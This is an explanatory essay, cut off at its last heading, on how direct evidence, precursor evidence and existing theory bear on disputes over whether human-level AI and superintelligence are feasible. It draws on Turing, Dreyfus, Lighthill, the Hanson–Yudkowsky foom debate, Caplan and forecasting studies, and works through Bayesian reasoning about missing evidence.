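# Direct evidence and existing knowledge in disputes over whether AI is feasible

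## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Since at least 1950, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued over how far that attempt can go, and much of the argument concerns evidence. Some want to see a more capable machine, or a close precursor of it, before they believe anyone can build one. Others hold that physics, computer science, neuroscience and the record of past technology already support a conclusion. The two sides can therefore disagree about what is feasible even when they agree on every fact about the machines of their day.

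The economist Bryan Caplan argued for waiting in *My Superintelligence Skepticism* (2013), a short post on the economics site Econlib. He wrote it in response to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free e-book of the debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had argued on a blog in late 2008, and in person in 2011, over whether an AI able to improve its own design would gain ability very fast. Yudkowsky called this "foom" and expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson expected slower gains, spread over many parties.

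Caplan agreed with Hanson about the pace, but he also saw little reason to expect superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one. He wrote that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination, and that the creatures we can observe show no clear tendency to make themselves smarter. High-IQ adults typically don't get smarter, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the one before. He falls back on "I'll believe it when I see it" when a prediction goes against everything he observes.

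The three men disagreed about the inference; none of them claimed that superintelligence existed. Carl, a reader who replied under Caplan's post, mostly granted the point about high-IQ adults, but explained it by saying that people lack the tools to re-engineer their own brains, whereas programmers already rewrite software. He also granted that self-reinforcing processes level off, but observed that human technology has often levelled off far beyond its nearest biological competitor. His examples included radar and nuclear weapons.

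Three years later, answering a separate challenge from Caplan, Yudkowsky (2016) described the difference as a choice between generalizations. He agreed that technology has long been good for people, but argued that this was a surface generalization and that a deeper one should override it. If telescopes showed an asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect gravity to change to protect the trend in living standards. Climate scientists likewise expect temperatures that no local thermometer has yet recorded, because the behaviour of carbon dioxide is a deeper regularity than past thermometer readings. Both examples favour his argument, since physicists have thoroughly tested gravity and the properties of carbon dioxide. Yudkowsky conceded that the corresponding laws for AI will not, and should not, feel that crisp to many people.

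Caplan was inferring as well. He took his rule that self-reinforcing processes level off from processes other than AI, and applied it to a machine he had never observed. The dispute is therefore not between people who observe and people who speculate.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the world's overall growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry, and drew from them what he called a weak prior about the next one. He argued that until people see substantial self-improvement by AI, they should rely on concepts that economists have already tested on real problems of growth. In the debate itself, he pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and who showed the public the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart's team came nowhere near taking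 over the world, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson read this as evidence against sudden takeovers by small projects. Yudkowsky accepted the history but concluded that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own capacity to improve.

### Four claims that debaters run together

A person who says that AI "won't happen" may be denying any of four claims. The first is that human-level AI, a machine that can do the intellectual work people do across most fields, is possible in principle, meaning that no known law of nature or mathematics rules it out. The second, stronger claim is that it is buildable, meaning that people can make it with resources they can obtain. The third is that it will arrive by a given date. The fourth is that it will behave in a given way once it exists, for instance by seeking power or by serving its owners faithfully.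 People can make the same four claims about superintelligence, and the answers may differ. Caplan's post, for example, is about superintelligence and contains little about human-level AI.

Laws and theorems bear most directly on what is possible in principle. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give a model example: conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, so nobody has to test each new design. A result of that strength against AI would settle the dispute. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) examined the most serious candidate of his time. Logicians, including Turing, had proved that for any given digital computer there are questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer at all. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limits. As Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012)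 note, builders of AI need not give it consciousness or human-like intentionality, so an argument that machines must lack them does not show that AI is impossible.

Evidence that human-level AI is buildable has to concern cost, hardware and know-how, because showing that something is physically possible isn't enough. No law of physics forbids a road tunnel under the Atlantic, for example, but nobody is about to pay for one. Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish grind, where more work and money will predictably reach the goal, from insight, where someone must first have a new idea. An engineer can estimate the job much as a project manager would if only grind remains, but the estimate is much less reliable if insight is still needed, even when success is certain in the long run.

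When AI will arrive is a separate question from whether it can be built, because the date also depends on the rate of progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that past forecasts of the date looked little better than random guesses. That finding weakens predictions of a particular year, but not the claim that AI can be built. Yudkowsky separated the two questions in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that no graph can show when AI capable of strong self-improvement will arrive, and that nobody knows whether it is near or far, but he was confident that such software could exist. Much of his argument with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a recorded 2009 conversation, was also about timing.

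Claims about behaviour are conditional on such a machine existing. The evidence for them comes from theories of goals and decision-making and from experiments on current systems. In his reply to Caplan, Yudkowsky listed several such claims separately, including that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that machines with very different goals would all seek resources. He asked Caplan which of them he denied. Someone can accept every claim on the list and still think that nobody will ever build the machine. Caplan similarly judged in 2013 that a superintelligence, if one came, would come gradually.

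If human-level AI arrives by 2040, then people can build it, and if people can build it, it is possible in principle. A proof that it is impossible would therefore also refute the claims that people can build it and that it will arrive by 2040. Its failure to arrive by 2040 would refute only the claim about the date.

### Direct evidence, precursor evidence and existing knowledge

Direct evidence is observation of the thing claimed, which in these disputes means a working system with the disputed ability. Precursor evidence is observation of weaker or partial systems one would expect to see before it. Existing knowledge is established theory and findings from which someone infers a claim about a system nobody has observed.

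Engineers routinely combine all three. Suppose a firm proposes a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from towers on straight sloping cables, with a longer main span than any bridge of its type. The designers can calculate the tension in each cable from elementary statics. A cable at angle θ to the deck that holds up a load W needs a tension of W / sin θ. At 30 degrees, a 200-tonne load requires a pull of 400 tonnes; at 20 degrees, which is closer to what the far end of a longer span would need, the same load requires about 585. This calculation is existing knowledge, and it applies to spans that no one has tried. The firm also has precursor evidence from shorter bridges of the same type and from a scale model in a wind tunnel. It has direct evidence for only parts of the claim, from a laboratory that pulls samples of the actual cable until they snap and from drillers who bring up the rock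 on which the towers will stand. Direct evidence about the whole bridge comes only after the owner has paid for it, when engineers park loaded trucks on the finished deck and measure how far it sags.

Few people would call it reckless to trust the bridge before that day. But theory can still mislead. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State correctly accounted for the steady push of the wind but overlooked that wind could also make the deck twist, and the bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened.

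The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because the bridge has drawings. Armstrong and colleagues observe that predictions about AI concern a machine that nobody has built and that has no detailed plans, which leaves little room for the usual cycle of hypothesis and test. An argument for AI from existing knowledge has to work from general facts about brains, computers and physics, whereas an argument about the bridge can include a calculation for each cable. The central question between the two sides is how much those general facts can support.

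Some sceptics would accept evidence short of a finished machine. Another contributor to Econlib (2009) complained that a thousand years could pass without anyone reverse-engineering the brain, and somebody would still say it could be done. He asked engineers to set milestones and bet money on them, and said he would probably bet against them. He was asking for precursor evidence, which is much easier to provide than a finished machine. Caplan later made his own bet on AI.

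### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express the prior probability, which is how likely someone takes the claim to be before counting the observation in question. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim C and evidence E:

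P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose two people disagree about the claim that engineers can build a certain machine within twenty years, and a weaker version of it now appears. Both think this had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 15 per cent chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 60 / 15, or 4. If one began at odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) and the other at 1 to 99 (1 per cent), the first moves to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent, and the second to 4 to 99, or about 4 per cent. They remain far apart even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. Three observations of that strength would multiply the odds by 64 and bring the doubter to about 39 per cent, provided that the observations are independent of one another once the truth of the claim is fixed, which three test scores from one machine rarely would be.

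In these terms, someone who says "I'll believe it when I see it" assigns low prior odds to AI and a likelihood ratio close to 1 to any evidence short of a working machine. Seeing such a machine would overcome almost any prior, because no one could see one if it were impossible to build. Yudkowsky looks for existing observations whose ratio differs from 1. In the interview with Horgan, he asked what people should see now if an AI's attempts to improve itself were bound to stall. One version of that view holds that humans cannot push AI past the human level because they are only human. If so, he argued, programmers should have met diminishing returns in computer chess once their programs passed the best players, and they did not. A sceptic can accept the whole chess record and still set the ratio near 1, by arguing that success at a single game would be just as likely if general intelligence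 were out of reach. The chess record cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how probable that record was under each hypothesis.

Yudkowsky also remarked that good forecasters often know the rule but rarely make up specific numbers. Most numbers one could put on AI are guesses. The rule is still useful for telling whether two people disagree about the starting odds or about how much an observation should change them.

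### The disputed machine has changed

In 1950 the disagreement was about whether a machine could hold a conversation. Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought much of the doubt he met arose because people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English. He called his own view a conjecture.

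The machine Turing predicted now exists. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. When GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, was instructed to play a slangy, introverted young person, interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. They were right in the other 27 per cent of games, far below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. Without those instructions, they were right 64 per cent of the time, which is still below the ceiling. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled them in only 23 per cent of games, so they were not simply guessing. Turing's date was about 25 years too early for this result, but he was right that people could build the machine.

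The result would not have satisfied everyone in 1950. Turing quotes a Professor Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and a five-minute chat cannot show that. The result also does not show human-level AI, which was what people disputed by 2009. The interrogators in the experiment mostly made small talk, and they judged by style and the flow of conversation more often than by knowledge or reasoning. In 2026 much of the argument is about systems that improve themselves or far exceed people, which Caplan, Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated. The same observation has a different role in each of these disputes. A program that passes for human in conversation is direct evidence for Turing's claim and precursor evidence for human-level AI, and people who accept both points can still disagree about what it implies for a machine that redesigns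 itself.

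## The case for demanding direct evidence

Someone who refuses to believe in human-level AI before seeing it may have good reasons for waiting. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Theories about complex systems often leave out something that matters.
2. People who have predicted the progress of AI from theory have a poor record.
3. Only a working system shows what the theory left out.
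4. Belief should therefore wait for a working system, or at least for close precursors of one.

A person can accept all four steps without thinking that human-level AI is impossible, since the conclusion is only that the question should stay open. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion but agrees that direct observation is the best test. He told Horgan that the way to find out whether there are goblins in a closet is to open it and look, and that calling the believers foolish doesn't settle the question. He added that people can sometimes peek through the crack of the door, and gave the record of computer chess as an example. The case for waiting depends on how badly such partial evidence has misled people in the past.

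### What early theories of thinking left out

A chess player in mid-game has about 30 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play n turns ahead, counting each side's turn separately, must examine about 30ⁿ lines. Four turns give 810,000 lines, and eight give about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two turns further in the same time, because two more turns multiply the work by 900. This growth is an example of combinatorial explosion. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey of AI for a British research council, the mathematician James Lighthill named researchers' failure to recognise the implications of combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments.

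Researchers could do that arithmetic without a champion-level chess program. But they could not calculate whether heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves, would reduce the numbers enough. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that nobody had yet found heuristics that did. The heuristics in use either excluded some good moves or left too many possibilities to search.

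Translation researchers overlooked a different problem. By 1954 one researcher had produced a mechanical dictionary that replaced words in one language with words in another, and many in the field thought a full translating machine was close. But choosing the right word depends on context, and nobody knew how to program that. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the problem. According to Dreyfus, the main result was a deeper knowledge of how complicated syntax and meaning are. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the researchers, later explained that his colleagues had quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the easy ones.

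The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often theories fail in this way. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is famous partly because most bridges stay up, as their designers calculated they would. A forecaster who expects omissions could lower her confidence instead of withholding belief. How far she should lower it depends on how accurate past forecasts in the field have been.

### The record of the optimists

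Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known forecasts at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, and that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. By then, most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In 1965 he added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

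The chess forecast is the easiest to check. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects dated predictions about AI, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concluded that the world was still some distance from the future Simon and Newell had described. It appeared two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but more than fifty years after the deadline.

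Dreyfus compared the forecasts with the results before 1967. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner at simplified chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw announced a program for the full game in 1958, and in its last official match, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would doubt that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Dreyfus found that game playing, problem solving and translation had all followed the same course, with dramatic early success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns.

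Dreyfus blamed a mistaken idea of progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 collection on AI, had defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, on this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The climber gains height, but he can never climb beyond the top of the tree. Dreyfus thought AI researchers were in the same position. They treated intelligence as a continuum on which a program could keep moving up, but he thought the techniques that worked for simple, fully defined problems would not carry over to everyday ones.

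Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that nobody had produced any evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as one a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written about the philosopher's stone. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of an impossibility proof as a reason for confidence, but his own examples limit what it proves. As he noted, people did eventually obtain gold from lead, by working on the atomic nucleus, and a spacecraft had already touched the moon. Both goals were attainable, but the people who failed had used the wrong method.

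Some of the complaints from Dreyfus's colleagues were about fairness. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on the charge that Simon had hidden the difficulties. Dreyfus praised Newell for his rare candour in listing unsolved problems in 1962. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) says that after the first burst of programs, Newell became increasingly occupied with finding and overcoming their limitations.

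Simon's failure supports the second premise less than it appears to, because he was not reasoning from theory alone. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from programs that already existed. They had precursor evidence but misjudged how far the precursor was from the goal. Dreyfus's tree-climber makes the same mistake. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for close precursors, since they would still have to judge which systems are close.

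Lighthill reached a similar view of the field as an outsider, after two months of reading and corresponding with researchers. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* points out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill found that programs succeeded when their makers supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow problem, such as inferring the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. Attempts at general methods had mostly disappointed. Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened by those dates. His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders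 for almost a decade.

### Ninety-five forecasts

Critics may have picked the famous cases of Simon and Lighthill's correspondents because those predictions failed. A systematic collection gives a fairer test. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled by searching the literature. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster gave one. For a group of experts he took the median answer, so a survey of many people counted as one forecast. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

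The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but many put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts suitable for that test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan. They thought poor performance was to be expected, because experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, which people who predict human-level AI rarely get.

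The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet listed how each forecaster had reached a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken that entry to identify the experts. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

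Armstrong then regrouped the data by the forecaster's occupation, which is the comparison that the original paper had meant to make:

| Group | Forecasts of AI in 10–25 years | Forecasts of AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who work on general AI are the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work. Even after the correction, every group but the last still tends to place AI a couple of decades away.

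The finding of wide disagreement also still holds, and it is enough to show that most of these dates cannot have been right. But the study gives only limited support to the premise about theory. Many of the forecasters offered a hunch rather than a theory, and others pointed to the growth of computing power without showing that AI needed nothing else. When Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions in 2014, they concluded that models did better than unaided expert judgement. The forecasts were also about when AI would arrive, so their failure does not show whether people can build it.

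### Turing on judging machines by earlier machines

Another argument for waiting is that no machine so far has had the ability in question. Turing thought that most claims that "a machine will never do X" came from judging machines by earlier ones, and said his opponents usually gave no support for them. He noted that people had recently reacted with disbelief when they were told what digital computers could do but not how they worked.

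His general objection was that "a very large part of space-time must be investigated" before such induction is reliable. Such induction can be weak in two ways, the first of which is that the sample may be too small. Suppose we examine 3,000 machines drawn at random from a population and find that none can hold a conversation. If one machine in a thousand could, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time, so the ability is probably rarer than that. A sample of five supports a much weaker conclusion. Even if 45 per cent of the population had the ability, a sample that small would contain no example about 5 per cent of the time.

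The other weakness is that the sample may be unlike the machine in dispute. The calculation holds only for machines from the same population, so 3,000 typewriters and looms provide no evidence about a computer. In 1950 only a handful of electronic computers stored their own programs, and Turing was writing about one with far more storage than any of them had. Caplan's 2013 argument, which generalizes from clever adults to machines, has the same weakness.

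A sceptic can fairly reply that every new machine differs from the old ones in some way, and that Turing needed a reason to think this difference mattered. His first reason was that many of the limitations of familiar machines came from their small storage, since even a thousand digits had been rare until fairly recently. His second was a mathematical result, that one digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other. In 1842 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed that the evidence available to her gave no reason to believe otherwise. But the engine was universal in the sense of that result, so if any digital computer could originate something, Babbage's could have too, given enough storage and speed. Without these two pieces of existing knowledge,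 Turing would have shown only that the sceptic's induction was weak, and would have had no grounds for expecting a thinking machine.

### The record of the sceptics

Sceptics have also made claims that are now outdated. In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds by how well a digital computer could perform them. He thought no program could translate natural language or recognise varied, distorted patterns, and he wrote that machines able to do such things could not be digital computers. He expected only limited success in chess and go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, an extreme form of the counting-out that Dreyfus thought inadequate. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest go players. By 2026 free services on ordinary digital computers could translate between more than a hundred languages,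 and phones could recognise their owners' faces.

Lighthill wrote in his 1973 report that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. Lighthill also judged that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and he doubted that anyone would produce translation programs versatile enough to sell. Speech recognition and translation programs are now everyday products.

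In his lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Michael Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas in which Dreyfus had found stagnation. He judged that systems using neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. This is generous about translation, because publishers and courts still rely on human translators for much difficult work. Problem solving has also become less of an exception, because in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

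A defender of Dreyfus can say that he was attacking a particular method. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart distinguished researchers who treated thinking as manipulating symbols from a rival school that tried to simulate the interactions of neurons and took learning as its model. The systems that overturned his claims about translation and pattern recognition came from the second school. In 1965 he even quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network. His diagnosis of programs with explicit rules has therefore held up much better than his claim about digital computers. He seems to have overlooked that a digital computer can simulate a machine with a quite different design, which Turing had explained fifteen years earlier.

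These cases do not show that sceptics are usually wrong. A dispute over whether machines will ever do something can be settled only when a machine does it, so the settled cases favour the optimists, whatever the truth about the open ones. The two sides' predictions about dates, however, can be compared fairly. Dreyfus was right that a computer would not win the chess title in 1967, and Lighthill was right to distrust the predictions for the 1980s. Simon was right that a computer could beat the champion but wrong about when. The optimists' mistakes were mostly about timing, and the sceptics made their worst mistakes when they concluded that programs would never do what they could not yet do.

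### Whether belief has to wait

Much of the history contradicts the remaining premise, that only a working system exposes what a theory has left out. Researchers learned about the role of context from translation programs that failed, and anyone could have predicted the combinatorial explosion with pencil and paper.

Some omissions come to light only when a machine works. Turing guessed that a program for his imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He calculated that sixty programmers, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, could write it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Llama 3.1, one of the language models that has since passed the five-minute test in a controlled experiment, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 digits each, that is about 6.5 trillion binary digits, more than six thousand times his figure. A smaller program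 might also pass, but no one in 1950 had a good way to find out that the estimate was so low. Turing's conclusion that people could build such a machine was still correct. Because an omission can make an estimate wrong while the argument still holds, a forecaster has to ask which parts of her conclusion depend on the estimate.

Turing conceded a good deal to people who prefer to wait for direct evidence. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out the mistakes in opposing views. He compared the mind to an atomic pile, in which one incoming idea might set off many more, but described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

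Even so, he immediately asked what people should do in the meantime if the experiment was to succeed. He suggested building a machine that learned like a child, and had already tried a simple one. His reason was that conjectures suggest useful lines of research, as long as everyone knows they are conjectures. A sceptic can agree, because a researcher may work on an idea for years without believing it. But if everyone had refused to take the idea seriously, nobody would have built the machine the sceptic was waiting to see.

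### Chess programs, test scores and language models

Waiting for direct evidence is a clear policy only if people can recognise it when it comes. Deep Blue's victory was direct evidence that a computer could beat the best human chess player, but whether it was evidence of general ability depends on what one thinks good chess requires. Turing reported in 1950 that many people thought chess would be the best place to begin building machines to compete with human intellect. Someone who believed that only a general intelligence could play at Deep Blue's level should have expected the first computer champion to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory counted against that belief and was very little evidence about when a general intelligence would come. Judging that an observation is direct evidence of general ability therefore relies on a theory, which the person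 asking for direct evidence had hoped to avoid.

The same problem arises more often with test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare systems, and one of the earliest was a set of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of them using rules of thumb that they thought resembled human reasoning. Hao Wang, a logician, then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any such rules. Dreyfus called it the field's greatest achievement in theorem proving, but concluded only that theorems of this kind do not need the sort of thinking that Simon was trying to reproduce. Wang's higher score was arguably weaker evidence of general ability than the Logic Theorist's.

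People who put more trust in benchmarks point out that the problems are the same for every system and that critics cannot change them after seeing the result. A good score is direct evidence that a system can solve those problems under those conditions. Inferring a general ability from the score requires assuming that the problems are a fair sample of the work in question and that the system had not already encountered the answers. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model trained on much of the public internet. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by using new problems, such as those of the 2025 Olympiad, but this does not make the sample more representative. Olympiad problems are short and have solutions that the organisers already know, unlike many problems at work.

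A language model is a harder case than Deep Blue because the same model can do many tasks, such as translating a letter, correcting a program and explaining a tax form. Success at each task is direct evidence of that particular ability, and together these successes are much better evidence of generality than any chess result. Critics object that the model may be repeating patterns from its training text. Turing anticipated this complaint and suggested an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it parrot fashion. His examiner asks the author of a sonnet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", then follows up on the answers. Anyone can now examine a language model in this way. The results still need interpreting, because a model may explain one point well and then make an elementary mistake about the next.

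Nobody has the authority to decide when direct evidence is sufficient, and forecasters have left the decision to very different judges. Simon's chess prediction needed only the result of a match. His theorem prediction required mathematicians to agree that the theorem was important, and his music prediction relied on the taste of critics. Turing fixed the length of the conversation and the interrogators' success rate in advance, so people can still check his prediction. He doubted that this would persuade everyone. He observed that when people are told how a machine might do something supposedly beyond it, they tend to find the method "rather base" and remain unimpressed.

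Some objections cannot be tested. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program which only manipulates symbols does not understand them, however well it answers. Armstrong and Sotala note that even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute some versions of this argument. If someone who holds one of those versions asks for direct evidence of understanding, nothing the machine does could provide it.

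## When missing evidence counts against a claim

Other requests for evidence fail because nobody could have the evidence yet, even if the claim were true. Yudkowsky discussed such requests in 2010 in the essay "You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof" and its appendices. His main example was a creationist who ignores the fossils and will accept only a film of apes evolving into humans. Yudkowsky called this a demand for particular proof, in which someone insists on one piece of evidence that the other side could not have and treats its absence as a reason to dismiss everything else.

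Yudkowsky thought such a demand was invalid as probability theory. He also took it as a sign that someone was defending a belief rather than trying to find out what was true, and he called it "logically rude", an expression from the philosopher Peter Suber. *Logical rudeness*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, applies the expression to people who insist on the film and ignore the fossils that biologists worked hard to dig up. But a rude or defensive person may still be right about AI, so only the complaint about probability bears on whether anyone can build it.

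### The missing film

Yudkowsky raised an obvious objection to his own complaint. A film of human evolution would make evolution more probable, so its absence ought to make evolution at least slightly less probable. The rules of probability require this, because a person's belief before a test should equal the average of her possible beliefs after it, weighted by the probability of each result. If one result would raise her belief, the other must lower it, so the creationist seems to have a small point.

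Yudkowsky answered by bringing in a second fact, which is whether anyone has a time camera, an imaginary device for filming the distant past. Let E stand for evolution, C for the existence of time cameras and V for the existence of the film. The argument then has four steps:

1. If time cameras exist, P(V | E, C) is close to 1 and P(V | not E, C) is close to 0. A missing film would then be strong evidence against evolution.
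2. If they do not exist, P(V | E, not C) and P(V | not E, not C) are both close to 0. Nobody has a film, whether or not evolution is true.
3. So once we know that there are no time cameras, the missing film tells us nothing more: P(E | not V, not C) = P(E | not C).
4. Natural selection does not need time cameras, so their absence is no evidence against it: P(E | not C) = P(E).

Suppose someone who knows no biology gives evolution a 50 per cent chance of being true and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that time cameras exist. If she hears only that there is no film of evolution, she should lower her belief in it to about 47 per cent, since the film might be missing because evolution is false. If she then learns that there are no time cameras, that fully explains the missing film, and her belief returns to 50 per cent.

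Statisticians say that the lack of cameras screens off the missing film. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, you learn nothing more about the question from the second. For example, suppose a friend has promised to ring you when her train arrives, and you haven't heard from her. The silence suggests that the train is late. If you then notice that your phone's battery is flat, the silence is no longer evidence of a delay, because the phone would have been silent even if the train had been on time.

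The fourth step is easy to overlook because it seems so obvious in the case of evolution. But suppose your phone isn't working because a storm has brought down the lines. Once you know the lines are down, the silence still adds no evidence about the train. But the storm may have stopped the train too, so the reason for the silence is itself evidence of a delay.

### Applying the argument to AI

The appendices apply the same reasoning to cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Some people say they will take it seriously once someone has revived a patient. Yudkowsky compared this to refusing to board an aeroplane until it has reached its destination. He replied that revival would probably need molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has. We would therefore see no revivals today even if revival will one day be possible.

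He discussed AI only briefly, writing that it was wrong to insist on seeing a complete human-level AI before admitting that work on making such machines safe was worthwhile. He described this case as "not precisely analogous" to the others and left the details as an exercise for the reader. His conclusion was also about whether safety work was worthwhile, which depends on costs and benefits as well as feasibility.

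To apply the argument to AI, we can replace the time camera with whatever people would need to build human-level AI, such as enough computing power and the right methods. Nobody had all of this in 2010. Given that, the absence of human-level AI is no further evidence against its feasibility, because nobody could have built it without the means. The third step of the argument therefore works as well for AI as for evolution.

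The fourth step does not, because the lack of time cameras has nothing to do with whether evolution is true, whereas decades of research without finding a way to build human-level AI may have something to do with whether it can be built. People might have had the means by 2010 if it can be built, and will never have them if it can't. The lack of means therefore explains why there is no direct evidence but also gives some reason to doubt that human-level AI is feasible, just as the storm explains the silent phone but also gives some reason to expect a late train.

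Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a weaker objection to scepticism about AI than to scepticism about evolution. It shows that the lack of a machine and the lack of means to build one are not two separate pieces of evidence, but they may still count against feasibility. How much they count depends on how likely people were to have built the machine by now if it can be built.

### How much a missing machine counts

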